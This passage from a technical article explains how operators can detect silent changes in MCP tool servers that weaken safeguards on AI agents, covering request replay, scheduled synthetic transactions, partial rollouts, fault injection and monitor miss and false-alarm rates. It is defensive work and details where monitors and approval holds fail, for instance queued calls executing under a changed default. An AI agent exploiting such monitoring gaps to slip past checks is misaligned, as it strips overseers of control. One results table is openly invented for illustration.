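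Finding a change that somebody can anticipate takes more random requests than targeted ones. If the agent leaves out `permanent` in 5% of its deletions, it takes 59 random deletions from its log to have a 95% chance of including one that the new default affects. A single request written to leave the field out is certain to be affected. *Accepted but Wrong* found a similar benefit from a single input aimed at a documented change. In ProbeID's test with the adding tool, a single request at the boundaries of the schema exposed a copy that was wrong for 15% of inputs in 60% of trials, compared with 10% for a random request. The size of that advantage depends on which inputs the change affects. Random requests remain useful for changes that nobody has foreseen.

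### When the formula is too optimistic

The formula assumes that each request has an independent chance of encountering the change. A gradual rollout breaks this assumption. If the new default has reached 5% of accounts and the operator sends 59 requests from one account, either every relevant request gets the new behaviour or none does. The chance of detection is 5%, the same as with one request. For a 95% chance of detection, the operator would need to send requests from 59 randomly chosen accounts.

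Sending the same 59 requests every day does not help either, because if a change affects none of them on Monday, it will affect none of them on Tuesday. It helps to store more requests and send different ones each day. With 590 stored requests and a different 59 sent each day, the chance of missing a change that affects 5% of requests on both of the first two days is about 0.2%. The operator has to record responses to all 590 requests in advance, because each new response must be compared with one from before the change.

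Requests copied from an agent's log often resemble each other. Fifty-nine calls from one clean-up task may all concern the same kind of folder and set `permanent=false` explicitly. The share *s* in the formula covers only the requests that the operator can draw. If the default for `permanent` changed, *s* would be zero in such a log, because none of the calls rely on the default, however large the real share is.

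Earlier requests can also affect the answers to later ones. Chen and colleagues tested a tool that adds 1 to a counter on every call and returns the total. When they replayed requests in the session where the references had been recorded, every answer differed although the tool had not changed. Starting a new session for each replay reduced the difference to zero. Even with new sessions, requests within a session depend on each other, so the formula does not apply to them and the whole session counts as the independent unit.

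Meeting a change is also different from reporting it. ProbeID raises an alarm when the average difference exceeds the normal variation by more than an allowance for unlucky samples, which for an error rate of 5% is

√(ln 40 / 2*m*).

The allowance is 0.24 for 32 requests and 0.06 for 512. In a further experiment, the team altered the answers of 22 locally run tools for about 5% of inputs and sent 512 requests to each tool. A sample that large almost certainly includes some altered inputs, but the average difference is still below the allowance, at about 0.05 at most, because the other 95% of the answers match. The alteration went undetected on 14 of the 22 tools.

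The team later added a stricter rule that drops the allowance when the program sends every stored request. The rule caught every alteration that a stored request reached, but it also rejected every legitimate update in the experiment that changed an answer, including updates that only added a field. These false alarms are acceptable on the few operations with safeguards if a person reads the alerts. If a tool has always given identical answers, one repeatable difference is worth checking. The allowance makes more sense for tools whose answers normally vary.

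### Eleven weeks of replays on published servers

To see how much real tools change, Chen and colleagues installed exact versions of 16 published MCP servers, which covered files, version control, databases, web search, documentation and weather. They recorded answers from 59 read-only tools and replayed the requests eleven times over eleven weeks.

When the team sent each request three times at the start, 35 tools gave the same answers every time and 16 did not. One documentation server's search ranking changed on nearly every call. The remaining eight tools, on two servers, returned only errors.

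By the end, the answers from seven of the 59 tools had changed by more than their normal variation, although no server's version number was different.

| Tools | What changed | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Three weather tools | Current conditions, forecast and air quality | Live weather data |
| Two file tools and one tool on a reference server | The wording of validation errors | A reinstallation, very probably with another version of a supporting library |
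| One tool that recommends AWS documentation | The recommendations | The service behind the tool; the team found no specific cause |

Pinning a server's version may not keep its behavior the same. The reinstalled servers had the same version numbers as before, but they build on a software kit that accepts two major versions of a validation library. The installer chose the library version afresh, and the error messages changed. Pinning a server therefore also requires a lock file, which fixes the version of every supporting library.

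The AWS tool changed gradually. On ProbeID's scale from 0 to 1, its answers differed from the originals by 0.10 after one day, 0.54 after 22 days and 1.00 after 55 days, while two other tools on the same server stayed at zero. An operator who stored new references after every replay would have compared each answer only with the previous one, and might never have seen a difference large enough to investigate. Replayed answers should instead be compared with those from the day of the last safeguard test, as should API descriptions.

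The last replay would have alerted an operator to differences in ten of the 59 tools. Three of these differed for reasons unrelated to the servers. Two had never returned a proper answer, and the third listed an extra directory because somebody had renamed a folder on the team's own machine. None of the ten differences clearly affects a safeguard, unless a host uses the wording of an error to decide whether the service refused a call. Replaying everything would therefore give poor alert precision here, but comparing only the facts that a safeguard uses, such as `restore_days`, would remove most of these alerts.

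Detection also depends on the alarm rule. When the team applied ProbeID's exact comparison to the last replay, with at most 32 requests per tool, it flagged only three of the seven tools that had changed, plus one that had not. Three of the four it missed had only one stored request. For one request the allowance is 1.36, which is more than the largest possible difference, so no answer could have raised an alarm.

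The sample is too selective to give a general rate of change. The team chose servers that came from reputable publishers and needed no access key, and a commercial file store may change more or less often. The team also called only tools that read data, so the census does not cover operations that delete it.

### Checking tools while an agent works

Chen and colleagues also tested whether replay protects an agent from wrong answers. They gave an agent running on Qwen2.5-32B, an older open model, 16 tasks from MCP-Bench, a set of tasks for agents that use MCP tools. The tasks used four servers for mathematics, unit conversion, medical formulas and scientific computing. In some runs, they replaced the servers with copies that had the same names and definitions but returned some wrong values. They planted these changes themselves rather than collecting updates from real providers.

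In the runs with checking, a gate replayed up to 512 stored requests to a tool and blocked the agent's call if the answers no longer matched the earlier ones. To find out which values were wrong, the team also sent each of the agent's calls to the original servers and compared the answers.

| Altered servers | Without checking | With checking |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers received by the agent | 93 of 1,476 | 20 of 1,159 |
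| Tasks with at least one wrong answer | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Calls refused | 0 | 102 |
| Task success | 100% | 100% |

The counts of affected tasks were the same in three repetitions. With unaltered servers, the gate made 269 checks and refused nothing.

Task success was 100% in every run, with the servers altered or unaltered and the gate on or off. The benchmark also has a language model rate how fully the agent completed each task, and those ratings were no lower with wrong values than with right ones. The agent used the same model, so the rater was hardly an independent judge. An operator watching these agents' success rate would have seen no sign that nearly every task contained a wrong number.

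All 20 wrong answers that got through came from two tools. One calculates the determinant of a matrix that the agent has saved by name. The stored requests named matrices that had never been saved, so the original and altered servers both replied that the matrix did not exist. The other tool converts several units in one call. Its schema is nested, and ProbeID's generator could produce only seven different requests for it, none of which used a conversion that had changed. Both tools passed no matter how many requests were replayed, because *s* in the formula was zero among the available requests and 1 − (1 − 0)^*m* is zero for every *m*.

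Better requests can probably fix this, but sending more of the same kind cannot. To test the determinant, the replay would have to open a new session, store a matrix and then request its determinant. To test the conversions, someone would have to write a few realistic lists by hand. `batch_delete(paths)` has a similar nested input, and filling it with invented paths from a generator would show only how the file store reports missing folders.

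In its full form, the gate made 126,428 replay calls for the agent's 1,323 calls, or about 96 for each, after 76,174 calls to record the references. With an exact comparison and 32 requests per check, it made 8,412 replay calls and left 22 wrong answers in eight tasks. Each setting had only one run in this comparison, so the difference between eight and nine tasks means little, but the reduction in calls is large. Speed depends mostly on the service. Sending 512 requests to a local tool took 0.66 seconds, while 96 requests to a public weather service took about four minutes. Few operators could hold each deletion for that long, so for a slow remote service, a scheduled replay is more practical than a check before every call.

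### What a matching answer leaves open

Like a contract test, a replay misses any side effect that does not appear in a response. A second request that reads the result can reveal it. Chen and colleagues tried this with a small data store whose altered copy silently ignored attempts to overwrite an existing value. Reading the value back after each write detected the altered copy in all 30 trials. The equivalent check for the file store is to delete a test folder and then list the trash.

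Such a sequence changes data, so each replay has to begin from the same state. Chen and colleagues recommend a fresh sandbox or a trial mode in which the service responds without carrying out the request. Many hosted services offer neither. The operator can recreate the test folder before each run, but if a failed run leaves a folder behind or a colleague tidies the test account, the resulting differences will look like drift.

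The stored requests also need to include calls that the tool should refuse. In another of the team's tests, a tool was supposed to return a secret only to callers with a valid token, but the altered copy returned it to anyone. Half of the stored requests carried an invalid token, and all of these and none of the others gave different answers. A set of only successful calls from the agent's log would have shown no differences.

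The reference response can be wrong. Suppose an operator had recorded DBHub's responses in version 0.22.2, including one to a statement that changed the database in read-only mode. Every replay would have matched until the fault was fixed, and the fix would have triggered the first alert. A reference response can also be uninformative. Ten of the 35 steady tools in the census returned an error for every request. Their responses will keep matching even if the tools' behaviour changes, because no stored request got past the error. Before storing a response, somebody should therefore check that it shows what the safeguard needs, such as an actual refusal, or a trash listing that contains at least one folder with a 30-day window.

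## Scheduled synthetic transactions in production

A synthetic transaction is a scripted sequence of calls that a program runs on a schedule against the production service with test data. It can show how the provider has set up the operator's own account, which contract tests cannot do because they usually run on a copy of the service. In the file store, the script can delete a folder, then look for it in the trash and restore it, as a member of staff would after the agent made a mistake.

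### Black-box monitoring and probers

The technique comes from site reliability engineering, which applies software engineering methods to running large online services. *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of Google's book on the subject, defines black-box monitoring as "testing externally visible behavior as a user would see it". White-box monitoring instead uses logs and measurements from inside the service. In black-box monitoring, a program called a prober sends the test requests. An operator who rents a file store can't see inside it, so a prober is usually the only option.

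The chapter calls black-box monitoring "fairly useless" for imminent problems. A prober therefore gives no warning before a release. At best, it raises an alert after the release but before the agent's first affected call.

Google's *Testing for Reliability*, another chapter of the book, starts from the rule that "known good requests should work, while known bad requests should error." It then sorts requests into three sets: bad requests, good requests that a tester can replay against production, and good requests that a tester can't.

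| Google's set | Example in the file store | Where to run it |
|---|---|---|
| Known bad requests | Purging the trash without the `files.admin` scope | Production, in an account with nothing of value |
| Known good requests that can be replayed against production | Deleting and restoring a marked test folder | Production |
| Known good requests that can't be replayed against production | Sharing a folder with a real customer | A test copy of the service |

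Google gives two reasons to send the same requests again in production, even if they passed before the release. The earlier test probably used a fake backend, and the parts of a service probably have separate release schedules, so nobody has tested the combination running in production. Configuration matters too, since new software or new configuration triggers most of Google's incidents, according to its *Canarying Releases*.

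### Requests that the service must refuse

Google's monitoring chapter lists a hypothetical fault in which a software update loses the access rules and allows every request, so anyone can read private content. Valid requests still succeed after the update, so users see no errors and a prober that sends only valid requests reports no problem. The prober would detect the fault immediately if it also sent a request that should fail.

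Testing refusals is especially important for safeguards because the agent's normal work rarely triggers them. If the provider lowers the permission required to purge the trash, the prober's attempt may be the first to succeed, so the trash in its account must contain only test folders.

The prober should send the purge request directly to the service. If the request went through the host and purging was on the approval list, the host would hold it and the service's own permission check would not be tested.

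The service may return an error for reasons unrelated to the permission rule, such as 429 because the prober has sent too many requests or 401 because its credential has expired. These errors don't show that the rule works, so the following code treats them as no result.

```python
def purge_verdict(status, still_in_trash):
    if 200 <= status < 300 or still_in_trash is False:
        return "ALERT"
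    if status == 403 and still_in_trash:
        return "refused"
    return "no result"
```

The second argument comes from listing the trash after the attempt. A missing folder triggers an alert even if the service returned 403.

### A transaction for the file store

The prober is a script that doesn't use a language model. It works in a test account, using a credential with the same role as the agent's, and sends its deletion requests through the same host and proxy as the agent. A second credential, used for cleanup, has the `files.admin` scope in the test account and no rights anywhere else.

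| Step | Passes if | Assumption it tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Create `/probe/<run number>` containing a file of random text | A separate read returns the same text | None, but later steps need a known start |
| 2. Send a deletion with `permanent=true` through the host | The host blocks it and the folder is still there | Every call passes through the check |
| 3. Delete the folder without the `permanent` field | The host and the service accept the call | None on its own |
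| 4. Read the old path, then list the trash | The folder has left the path and is in the trash, with a restore date 30 days away | Omitting the field is safe, and a successful answer means a finished deletion |
| 5. Restore the folder | A separate read finds it at the old path | Staff can undo the agent's deletions |
| 6. Compare the text and the sharing settings with the originals | Both match | Restoring brings back the whole folder and doesn't expose it to anyone new |
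| 7. Delete it again with `permanent=false`, then try to purge the trash | The service refuses and the folder is still in the trash | The agent's role cannot end the restore window |
| 8. Purge the trash with the clean-up credential | The service accepts and the trash is empty | None, but it confirms that step 7 failed for lack of permission |

The last step removes the test folder. It also serves as the control for the refusal in step 7, the same role the caller with `files.admin` has in the safeguard's contract.

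Step 3 alone can't show what happened to the folder, because the service returns a 200 status in at least three situations: it has moved the folder to the trash, destroyed it under a new default, or queued the deletion. Google counts a 200 with the wrong content as an error and notes that only end-to-end tests can detect it.

In *Demystifying and Checking Silent Semantic Violations in Large Distributed Systems*, Lou, Jing and Huang (2022) studied 109 real failures in which a system violated its guarantees to users without reporting an error. In one, the message system Kafka confirmed to a client that it had stored some messages and then lost them. In another, users of the database HBase noticed a fault only because two read operations reported different sizes for the same files. The separate reads in the synthetic transaction can expose a false success in the same way.

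A separate read can also be misleading if it runs too soon. Many services take a few seconds to show a change everywhere, so the script should repeat the read for, say, up to a minute before it reports that the folder is missing from the trash. It should also record how long the change took to appear. If deletion becomes asynchronous, that time may grow from two seconds to forty, and the operator will see the change in the recorded times even though every step passes.

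### Testing a restore window that lasts 30 days

The transaction shows that staff can restore a folder a few seconds after its deletion, but not that they can still restore it two weeks later, when the reviewer looks. The service gives a restore date in step 4, but the transaction doesn't test whether that date is correct.

This gap matters because 67% of the failures that Lou and colleagues collected violated a guarantee that was supposed to hold after the operation had finished, such as keeping a file available until somebody deletes it. In 40% of all the cases, the guarantee held at first and failed partway through. Maintenance work, such as an upgrade or the removal of a server, triggered 23% of the failures. A test folder that spends weeks in the trash goes through the same maintenance as the agent's deleted folders, but one restored after ten seconds does not.

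The operator can keep a set of folders deleted on successive days in a second test account, whose trash the first transaction doesn't empty. Every day at the same time, the prober restores the folder that it deleted 29 days earlier, compares its contents with the original and deletes a new one. After each run, the trash contains 29 folders, aged from 0 to 28 days. Restoring at 29 days rather than 30 avoids a race with the provider's clean-up job. The set takes 29 days to fill, so the operator should start it well before relying on it.

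If the provider cuts the window to 7 days and applies the cut to folders already in the trash, about three quarters of the set disappears and the next daily restore fails. The alert comes half a day after the cut on average, which is too late to recover anything the agent deleted by mistake more than a week earlier.

If the cut applies only to later deletions, the old test folders keep their 30 days and the prober keeps restoring them. The first test folder under the new rule enters the trash half a day after the change, on average, and the prober tries to restore it 29 days later. By then, everything the agent deleted in the first 22.5 days after the change is beyond recovery. At two deletions an hour, that is 1,080 folders, though only those deleted by mistake matter.

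Listing the trash every day shortens this delay. The prober can compare each listing with the folders that should be there and report the first one that disappears early. The table compares the average delays, assuming that the provider removes expired folders promptly.

| Check | Cut applies to folders already deleted | Cut applies only to later deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Read the restore date of a new deletion every 15 minutes | About 10 minutes | About 10 minutes |
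| List the staggered set once a day | Half a day | About 8 days |
| Restore the oldest folder once a day | Half a day | 29.5 days |

The first check is by far the fastest, but it works only if the service supplies a restore date and the provider keeps it accurate. The daily list doesn't depend on the date, and the restore also detects a folder that is still on the list but has lost its contents. All three use few enough resources to run together.

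An operator who needs to protect only the fortnightly review can restore folders at 15 days instead of 29. The set then contains 15 folders, and a cut in the retention period that affects only later deletions causes a restore to fail after 15.5 days on average. The prober would not detect a cut from 30 days to 20, but that cut doesn't harm the review.

### How long detection takes

Suppose the prober starts a run every *T* minutes, each run takes *R* minutes, and a change takes effect at a random time. The next run starts *T*/2 minutes later on average and reports at its end, so the mean detection delay is

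*T*/2 + *R*.

The longest delay is *T* + *R*. The following figures assume a two-minute run, a changed default that affects every deletion, and an agent that deletes two folders an hour.

| Interval | Runs a day | Mean delay | Folders destroyed before the alert, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 288 | 4.5 minutes | 0.15 |
| 15 minutes | 96 | 9.5 minutes | 0.32 |
| 1 hour | 24 | 32 minutes | 1.1 |
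| 1 day | 1 | 12 hours | 24 |

With a 15-minute interval and evenly spaced deletions, the alert arrives before the agent's next deletion about 68% of the time (1 − 9.5/30). This helps only if the alert stops the agent. If the alert is an email that somebody reads an hour later, the agent will have deleted two more folders.

The operator can also calculate the interval from an acceptable loss. An average loss of one folder allows a mean delay of 30 minutes, so *T* = 2 × (30 − 2) = 56 minutes. Google's advice on intervals is based on availability, not on how fast an agent can do damage. For a website that may be down for about nine hours a year, Google considers checking for success more than once or twice a minute probably unnecessary.

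Waiting for a second scheduled failure before raising the alert adds one interval to the detection delay. With a 15-minute schedule, the mean delay grows from 9.5 to 24.5 minutes. Repeating the transaction immediately after a failure instead adds only two minutes.

### Changes that reach only some accounts

Providers often release a change in stages. Google describes rollouts that "gradually shuffle users around" while engineers monitor each stage. If a change has reached a share *s* of accounts and the operator has *n* test accounts that the provider assigns to the rollout independently, the chance that at least one test account has the change is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*, the formula used earlier for replayed requests.

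| Share of accounts with the change | 1 test account | 10 test accounts | 59 test accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 95% |
| 25% | 25% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Ten accounts are a reasonable compromise if the provider is going to expand the rollout. They will probably miss the change at the 5% stage and very probably detect it by the 25% stage. But a provider may instead run an experiment on 5% of accounts for months, or give a feature only to customers on a certain plan.

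A single fixed test account may then never get the change, because many rollout systems use an account's identifier to assign it to the same group on every run. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* recommends a similar approach for overloaded services, which may send errors to "a consistent subset of clients" to protect everyone else. A test account outside that subset would receive no errors.

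If the provider rolls out a change to whole companies at a time, all test accounts in the operator's company get it at the same time as the agent's account, so the operator needs only one test account.

In a rollout by server, if 5% of the provider's servers have the new default and each call goes to a random server, every run has an independent 5% chance of encountering it. The first encounter takes 20 runs on average, or about five hours with a run every 15 minutes.

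For an operator with one agent, it matters more whether the agent's account has the new default than whether other customers' accounts do. The surest way to find out is to run part of the transaction in that account with the agent's own credential. Creating, deleting and restoring a marked folder puts nothing else at risk. The purge attempt has to stay in the test account, because a successful purge in the agent's account would empty the real trash.

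This check can't detect when an administrator widens the agent's role but not the test account's. If both get their permissions from the same group, the prober can detect changes to the group. To detect changes made only to the agent, the prober can compare the agent's list of permissions, if the service provides one, with the approved list.

Testing the agent's own credential with a request to purge a folder that has never existed is risky. The service should return a 403 if the caller lacks the right to purge and a 404 if the caller has it. But if the service ignores the field that names the folder, as it may after an update, the request could purge everything.

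### What goes wrong

**Test accounts differ from real ones.** The test account may have a cheaper plan, a different region or its own retention setting. The host may also treat the account differently. In the example, a person has to approve every call to `delete_folder`, but nobody will approve two test deletions every 15 minutes, so the operator has to exempt the prober. The operator should tie the exemption to the test account's credential, because the agent could also use an exemption that applied to any path beginning with `/probe/`. Once a day, the prober can send a deletion without the exemption to confirm that the host holds it for approval.

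Google uses configuration tests to find differences between a running service's configuration and its stored configuration file. If the file store lets customers read their settings, a similar daily script can compare the test account's settings with those of the agent's account. If the accounts differ in retention, region or plan, the synthetic transaction shows less about the agent's account.

**The prober can use up the rate limit.** Each run makes about 15 calls, so running it every 15 minutes adds about 1,440 calls a day, while the agent makes 48 deletions. If the two share a limit, the prober can cause the agent's calls to be refused. The prober should have its own limit where possible, and the operator should ask the provider whether automated tests are allowed.

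**A failed run leaves data behind.** If the script stops after step 3, its folder stays in the trash. Giving each run a new number prevents the next run from mistaking that folder for its own, and step 8 will remove the leftover folder. Staff might also remove the staggered set, so the folder names should make their purpose obvious. Any clean-up script can delete the wrong things. Google gives the example of a tool that finds home directories whose owners are missing from a damaged user list. The tool should report the mismatch rather than delete the directories.

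**The script is unreliable.** Suppose 0.5% of runs fail because of a timeout or a slow network. At 96 runs a day, that causes a false alarm about every two days. If the prober repeats each failed run once and failures are independent, false alarms fall to less than one a year. But failures are often not independent, because a ten-minute outage affects both attempts. Repeating a run can also hide a real change that has reached only some servers, so the prober should record every first failure. An unexpected success in the purge test should raise an alert at once, without a repeat.

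Running synthetic transactions in 59 paid accounts would cost $708 a month, assuming $12 per account, plus almost nothing to store a few small files. That may be reasonable for a company whose agents work in thousands of customer accounts. For a single agent, a transaction in its own account is cheaper and more informative.

**Some operations have no safe test version.** The prober can share a test folder with an address the operator owns, but it can't undo a payment or a notice to a regulator. For operations that can't be undone, the operator has to rely on a trial mode, a test copy or a written commitment from the provider.

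### Failures that probes miss

One function of a service can fail while the rest keep working, and a simple health check may not detect the failure. Lou, Huang and Smith (2020), in *Understanding, Detecting and Localizing Partial Failures in Large System Software*, studied 100 such partial failures in five widely used systems, including the database Cassandra and the Apache web server. Specific conditions, inputs or faults in other processes triggered 71% of the failures, and 15% were silent, with consequences such as lost data or wrong results.

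The team then reproduced 22 partial failures in six systems and compared several detectors, each of which ran every second.

| Detector | How it works | Failures detected |
|---|---|---|
| Watchdog | Repeats the program's own risky operations with its current data | 20 of 22 |
| Signal checker | Reads logs and health measurements | 11 |
| Resource checker | Monitors memory, disk and threads | 9 |
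| Client checker | Examines the responses that clients receive | 7 |
| Probe checker | Calls internal functions with synthetic requests | 3 |

The four simpler detectors together found 14. The probe checker raised no false alarms in the team's tests, while the signal checker raised them in up to 9.6% of its runs on one system. A probe's alert was therefore trustworthy, but the lack of one was only weak evidence that the system was working.

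The result doesn't apply directly to the file store. The probe checker ran inside the program, whereas a synthetic transaction comes from outside and tests the whole path to the stored data. Many of the failures it missed affected internal work that clients don't immediately see, but a safeguard depends mostly on behaviour that they do see. An outside operator can't use the watchdogs, because a tool generates them from the program's code. They also detected silent errors poorly, and those are the most dangerous kind for a safeguard.

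In *Deriving Semantic Checkers from Tests to Detect Silent Failures*, Lou, Parikesit and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to a synthetic transaction. They reproduced 20 real silent failures in four systems and continuously ran 291 of the developers' own tests against the running servers. The tests detected one of the 20 failures. They also raised false alarms in 47.4% of checks on average, because many relied on details of the test environment. Removing unsuitable tests, including any that failed in a trial run, cut the false alarm rate to below 2% on every system. Operators should similarly run a new transaction for a week or two before relying on its alerts.

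One example shows why the detection rate is low. ZooKeeper, a service that helps other programs coordinate, is supposed to delete certain temporary entries when the client that created them disconnects. An existing test created an entry named `/stest`, disconnected and checked that the entry had gone. In the real failure, ZooKeeper kept only some of the entries it should have deleted, and none was named `/stest`, so the test would have passed throughout.

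A test folder with one small text file has the same weakness, because it will never trigger a fault that affects only folders with more than 10,000 files or only names with accented letters. The prober should vary the size, depth, names and sharing settings of its folders, copying these features from folders that the agent has deleted in real use.

Lou and colleagues' tool detected 15 of the 20 failures. It separates a test's checks from its actions, replaces fixed names such as `/stest` with variables, and runs the checks after a real client performs the matching action. The operator can use this idea without the provider's code. After each real deletion, the host confirms that the folder is in the trash and that its restore date is 30 days away, and it holds the agent's next deletion until both checks pass.

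This adds 48 reads a day and covers the real account, credential and folder. Under the new default, the agent would lose one folder and then stop. If the prober detects the change first, it can prevent that loss. It also covers operations that the agent rarely or never uses, such as purging.

Both studies concern bugs, which often appear only under unusual conditions. A provider that deliberately changes a default usually changes it for every call that omits the field, so a transaction should detect deliberate drift much more reliably than these figures suggest. Bugs are still part of the problem, however. Wu, Pan and Huang (2024), in *Efficient Exposure of Partial Failure Bugs in Distributed Systems*, found 20 new partial failure bugs in the then-latest releases of six extensively tested systems.

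## Which changes each method catches, and how to test the monitors

The eight changes to the file store give the five methods a common test. The table below predicts what each method would detect, based on how it works. These are not measured results. Each entry begins with one of four outcomes, followed by the condition it depends on:

- **Before release:** the alert can come before the change reaches production.
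- **After release:** the alert comes when the change is live, but before the agent makes a call that the change affects.
- **By chance:** detection depends on something the operator can't arrange.
- **Not at all:** the method has no way of detecting the change.

For a scheduled check, "after release" also requires a run to finish before the agent's next affected call. For the wider credential, "release" means the moment the administrator changes the role.

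| Change | Schema comparison | Pinning | Contract test | Replay | Synthetic transaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `permanent` becomes `mode` | Before release, if the provider publishes the description early | After release, if the tool definition changes too | Before release, if the provider runs the safeguard's contract | After release, if a stored deletion contains `permanent=true` | By chance: only if the service rejects the old name |
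| The default becomes permanent | Before release, if an early description states the default | After release, if the definition states the default | Before release, if the provider runs the contract | After release, if a stored deletion omits the field | After release, if the script omits the field |
| `batch_delete` appears | Before release, if the rules report new operations in an early description | After release, if the operation becomes a tool | Not at all: no test calls it | Not at all: no stored request calls it | Not at all: the script doesn't call it |
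| The restore window shrinks | By chance: only if the text mentions the window | By chance: only if the text mentions the window | Before release, if the code sets the window | After release, if a test deletion returns a restore date | After release, if the restore date is accurate |
| The endpoint moves | Before release, if an early description lists the new address | After release, if the pin covers the address that answers | Not at all: the test runs on a copy | After release, if the client reports redirects | After release, if the script takes the agent's route |
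| The agent's role widens | Not at all: a description doesn't list a credential's rights | After release, if the server lists tools by credential | Not at all: the test has its own credentials | After release, if a stored request reads the agent's permissions | After release, if the test account shares the agent's group |
| Deletion becomes asynchronous | Before release, if an early description declares the new answer | By chance: only if the definition describes the output | Before release, if the status code or body changes | After release, if the answer changes or a second read follows | After release, if a longer delay raises an alert |
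| 5% of accounts get the new default | By chance: only if the provider documents the rollout | By chance: only if the account's own tool list states it | By chance: only if the build turns the rollout on | By chance: 5% for each test account | After release, if the script runs in the agent's account |

### Gaps in otherwise good methods

Like contract tests, replays and synthetic transactions miss `batch_delete` because they send only calls that somebody wrote in advance. All three still pass on the day the operation appears, even though the model may choose the new tool that same day. Two methods can find it, and pinning is the safer of them because it also withholds the tool from the model.

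The tool list can reveal the wider credential even though the API description can't, but only if the server lists just the tools each credential allows. If it shows every tool to every caller, the purge tool was already on the list and no hash changes.

The synthetic transaction tests the most realistic path, but it can miss the renamed field. If the service ignores the old name, every step still passes because the host blocks the only test deletion that would behave differently. To catch the rename, the script can include a test from the safeguard's contract that bypasses the host, sends one deletion with `permanent=true` to the service in the test account, and checks that the folder is permanently deleted.

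Even a quick alert may not stop a call that is already waiting for approval. Kim and Kang tested this with a synthetic tool and a hosted model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model left the recipient out of its call when the tool's definition gave a safe default. While the call waited for approval, the server changed the default and sent a notice that its tool list had changed. The agent software kept the old call, and the new default took effect in all 12 held calls. An operator who pins definitions should therefore also cancel any waiting calls to a tool whose hash has changed.

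Pinning and synthetic transactions together cover all eight changes without any help from the provider, if their conditions hold. But those conditions are easy to get wrong. The operator may mistakenly believe that the test account belongs to the agent's permission group, or that the pin covers the right address. Introducing the changes on purpose shows whether the monitors catch them.

### Introducing one change at a time

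Engineers call this fault seeding or fault injection. The operator needs a copy of the service that can be reset, such as a provider's sandbox or a small imitation, and a stand-in, a program that sits in front of the copy and relays every call. With no change switched on, the stand-in passes everything through untouched. It can imitate most of the eight changes with a few lines of code each:

- For the new default, it adds `permanent=true` to every deletion that omits the field.
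- For the shorter window, it returns a restore date 7 days ahead and removes older folders from the trash listing.
- For the new operation, it adds `batch_delete` to the tool list and carries it out as a series of ordinary deletions.
- For asynchronous deletion, it answers at once and forwards the request 40 seconds later.
- For the partial rollout, it applies the new default to a random 5% of account identifiers.

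The wider credential needs no code, because the operator can simply give the test credential another right.

The stand-in should alter exactly what the real change would alter. If it changes both the default and the published description, schema comparison has a fair chance of detecting the change. If it changes only the behaviour, as a provider might by editing a configuration file, schema comparison will probably miss it. Both can happen, so the operator should test them separately.

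The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the monitors and safeguards with no change. The monitors should raise no alerts and the safeguards should work.
2. Introduce one change at a random time and leave the monitors on their normal schedule.
3. Test the safeguard itself. A script sends the calls that the safeguard should stop or make reversible, then checks what has happened to the folders. A script is better than the agent here because a model might not make the dangerous call in every run.
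4. Record whether the safeguard worked, failed open or failed closed, which monitors raised an alert, and when.
5. Remove the change, reset the copy and repeat at another time of day.

Whether a change counts as harmful depends on the result of step 3. The new default destroys folders in one setup but has no effect in another, where the host writes `permanent=false` into every call. An operator who instead classified changes in advance, based on what they expected to happen, would repeat any mistake made in designing the monitors.

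With this procedure, the operator can send a contract's requests to the stand-in to see whether they would detect a change, but only the provider's team can test whether the contract runs before each release.

### Miss rate, false-alarm rate and delay

Three figures summarise the results for a monitor or a combination of monitors.

miss rate = harmful changes with no alert in time ÷ all harmful changes

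false-alarm rate = harmless changes with an alert ÷ all harmless changes

The median detection delay covers all harmful changes, with a missed change counted as an infinite delay. Leaving out the missed changes would make a poor monitor look fast.

The following results are invented to show the calculation. The operator checks pinned definitions once an hour and runs the synthetic transaction every 15 minutes. All eight changes defeat a safeguard.

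| Change | Delay with pinning | Delay with the transaction | Earlier alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed field | 12 minutes | missed | 12 minutes |
| New default | 25 minutes | 9 minutes | 9 minutes |
| `batch_delete` | 40 minutes | missed | 40 minutes |
| Shorter window | missed | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Moved endpoint | missed | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Wider role | 33 minutes | missed | 33 minutes |
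| Asynchronous deletion | missed | 14 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Partial rollout | missed | missed | missed |

Each method alone misses four of the eight changes (50%), and together they miss one (12.5%). The median detection delay for the combination is 13 minutes, halfway between the fourth and fifth shortest delays of 12 and 14 minutes. Pinning alone has no finite median because it missed half of the changes. Reporting the 29-minute median for the changes it did detect would be misleading.

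In these rates, a change counts as caught no matter how late the alert arrives. If the operator needs an alert within 30 minutes, the alerts for `batch_delete` and the wider role come too late, and the combined miss rate rises to three in eight, or 37.5%.

Suppose the operator also introduces 12 harmless changes, such as corrected grammar, a new search field and a short outage. Pinning raises an alert for nine of them, a false-alarm rate of 75%. The transaction raises an alert for one other, a rate of 8%. The combined rate is 83%. Adding a monitor never raises the miss rate and never lowers the false-alarm rate, so the operator has to look at both.

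Kim and Kang give a real example of that trade-off. Six calls were waiting while a server changed version. Under the new version, three would still create a private resource, but the other three would create a public one. A rule that accepted only the exact original version stopped all six, including the three safe calls. Approving the new release as a whole let all six through. Their system, which works out the effect of each call from the server's source code, stopped only the three harmful calls, but most operators who use an outside service don't have its source code.

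The harmless set should resemble the service's ordinary disturbances. In weekly checks by Liu and colleagues, the main errors behind the decline in working hosted servers were "bad request" (18.9%) and "internal server error" (16.7%), so a realistic set would include both.

How much work the alerts cause depends on how often harmless changes occur, as well as on the false-alarm rate per change. The number of changes is easy to miscount. Bharti first estimated about 20 description changes a day in the MCP registry, based on the share of servers that had changed at all. Counting the changes directly gave 38.7 a day over the last 30 days of the study. The first method had left out servers that arrived during the period and counted repeated changes only once.

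### Why introduced changes can flatter a monitor

Published tests of this kind show high detection rates, but often the same people chose both the changes and the checks.

*From Prompts to Contracts* (Ahn and Kim, 2026) describes an agent that writes investment briefings on Korean companies, with code that checks each answer. To test the checks, Ahn and Kim took one valid test case and made seven copies, each breaking one rule, such as which company the question concerns, which sources the answer cites or how long it may take. The original passed, and all seven copies failed, each only on the check for its own rule. This confirms that the checks work at all, which was the purpose of the test. It doesn't show how many other faults would get through, because the test included only faults that the checks were written to catch.

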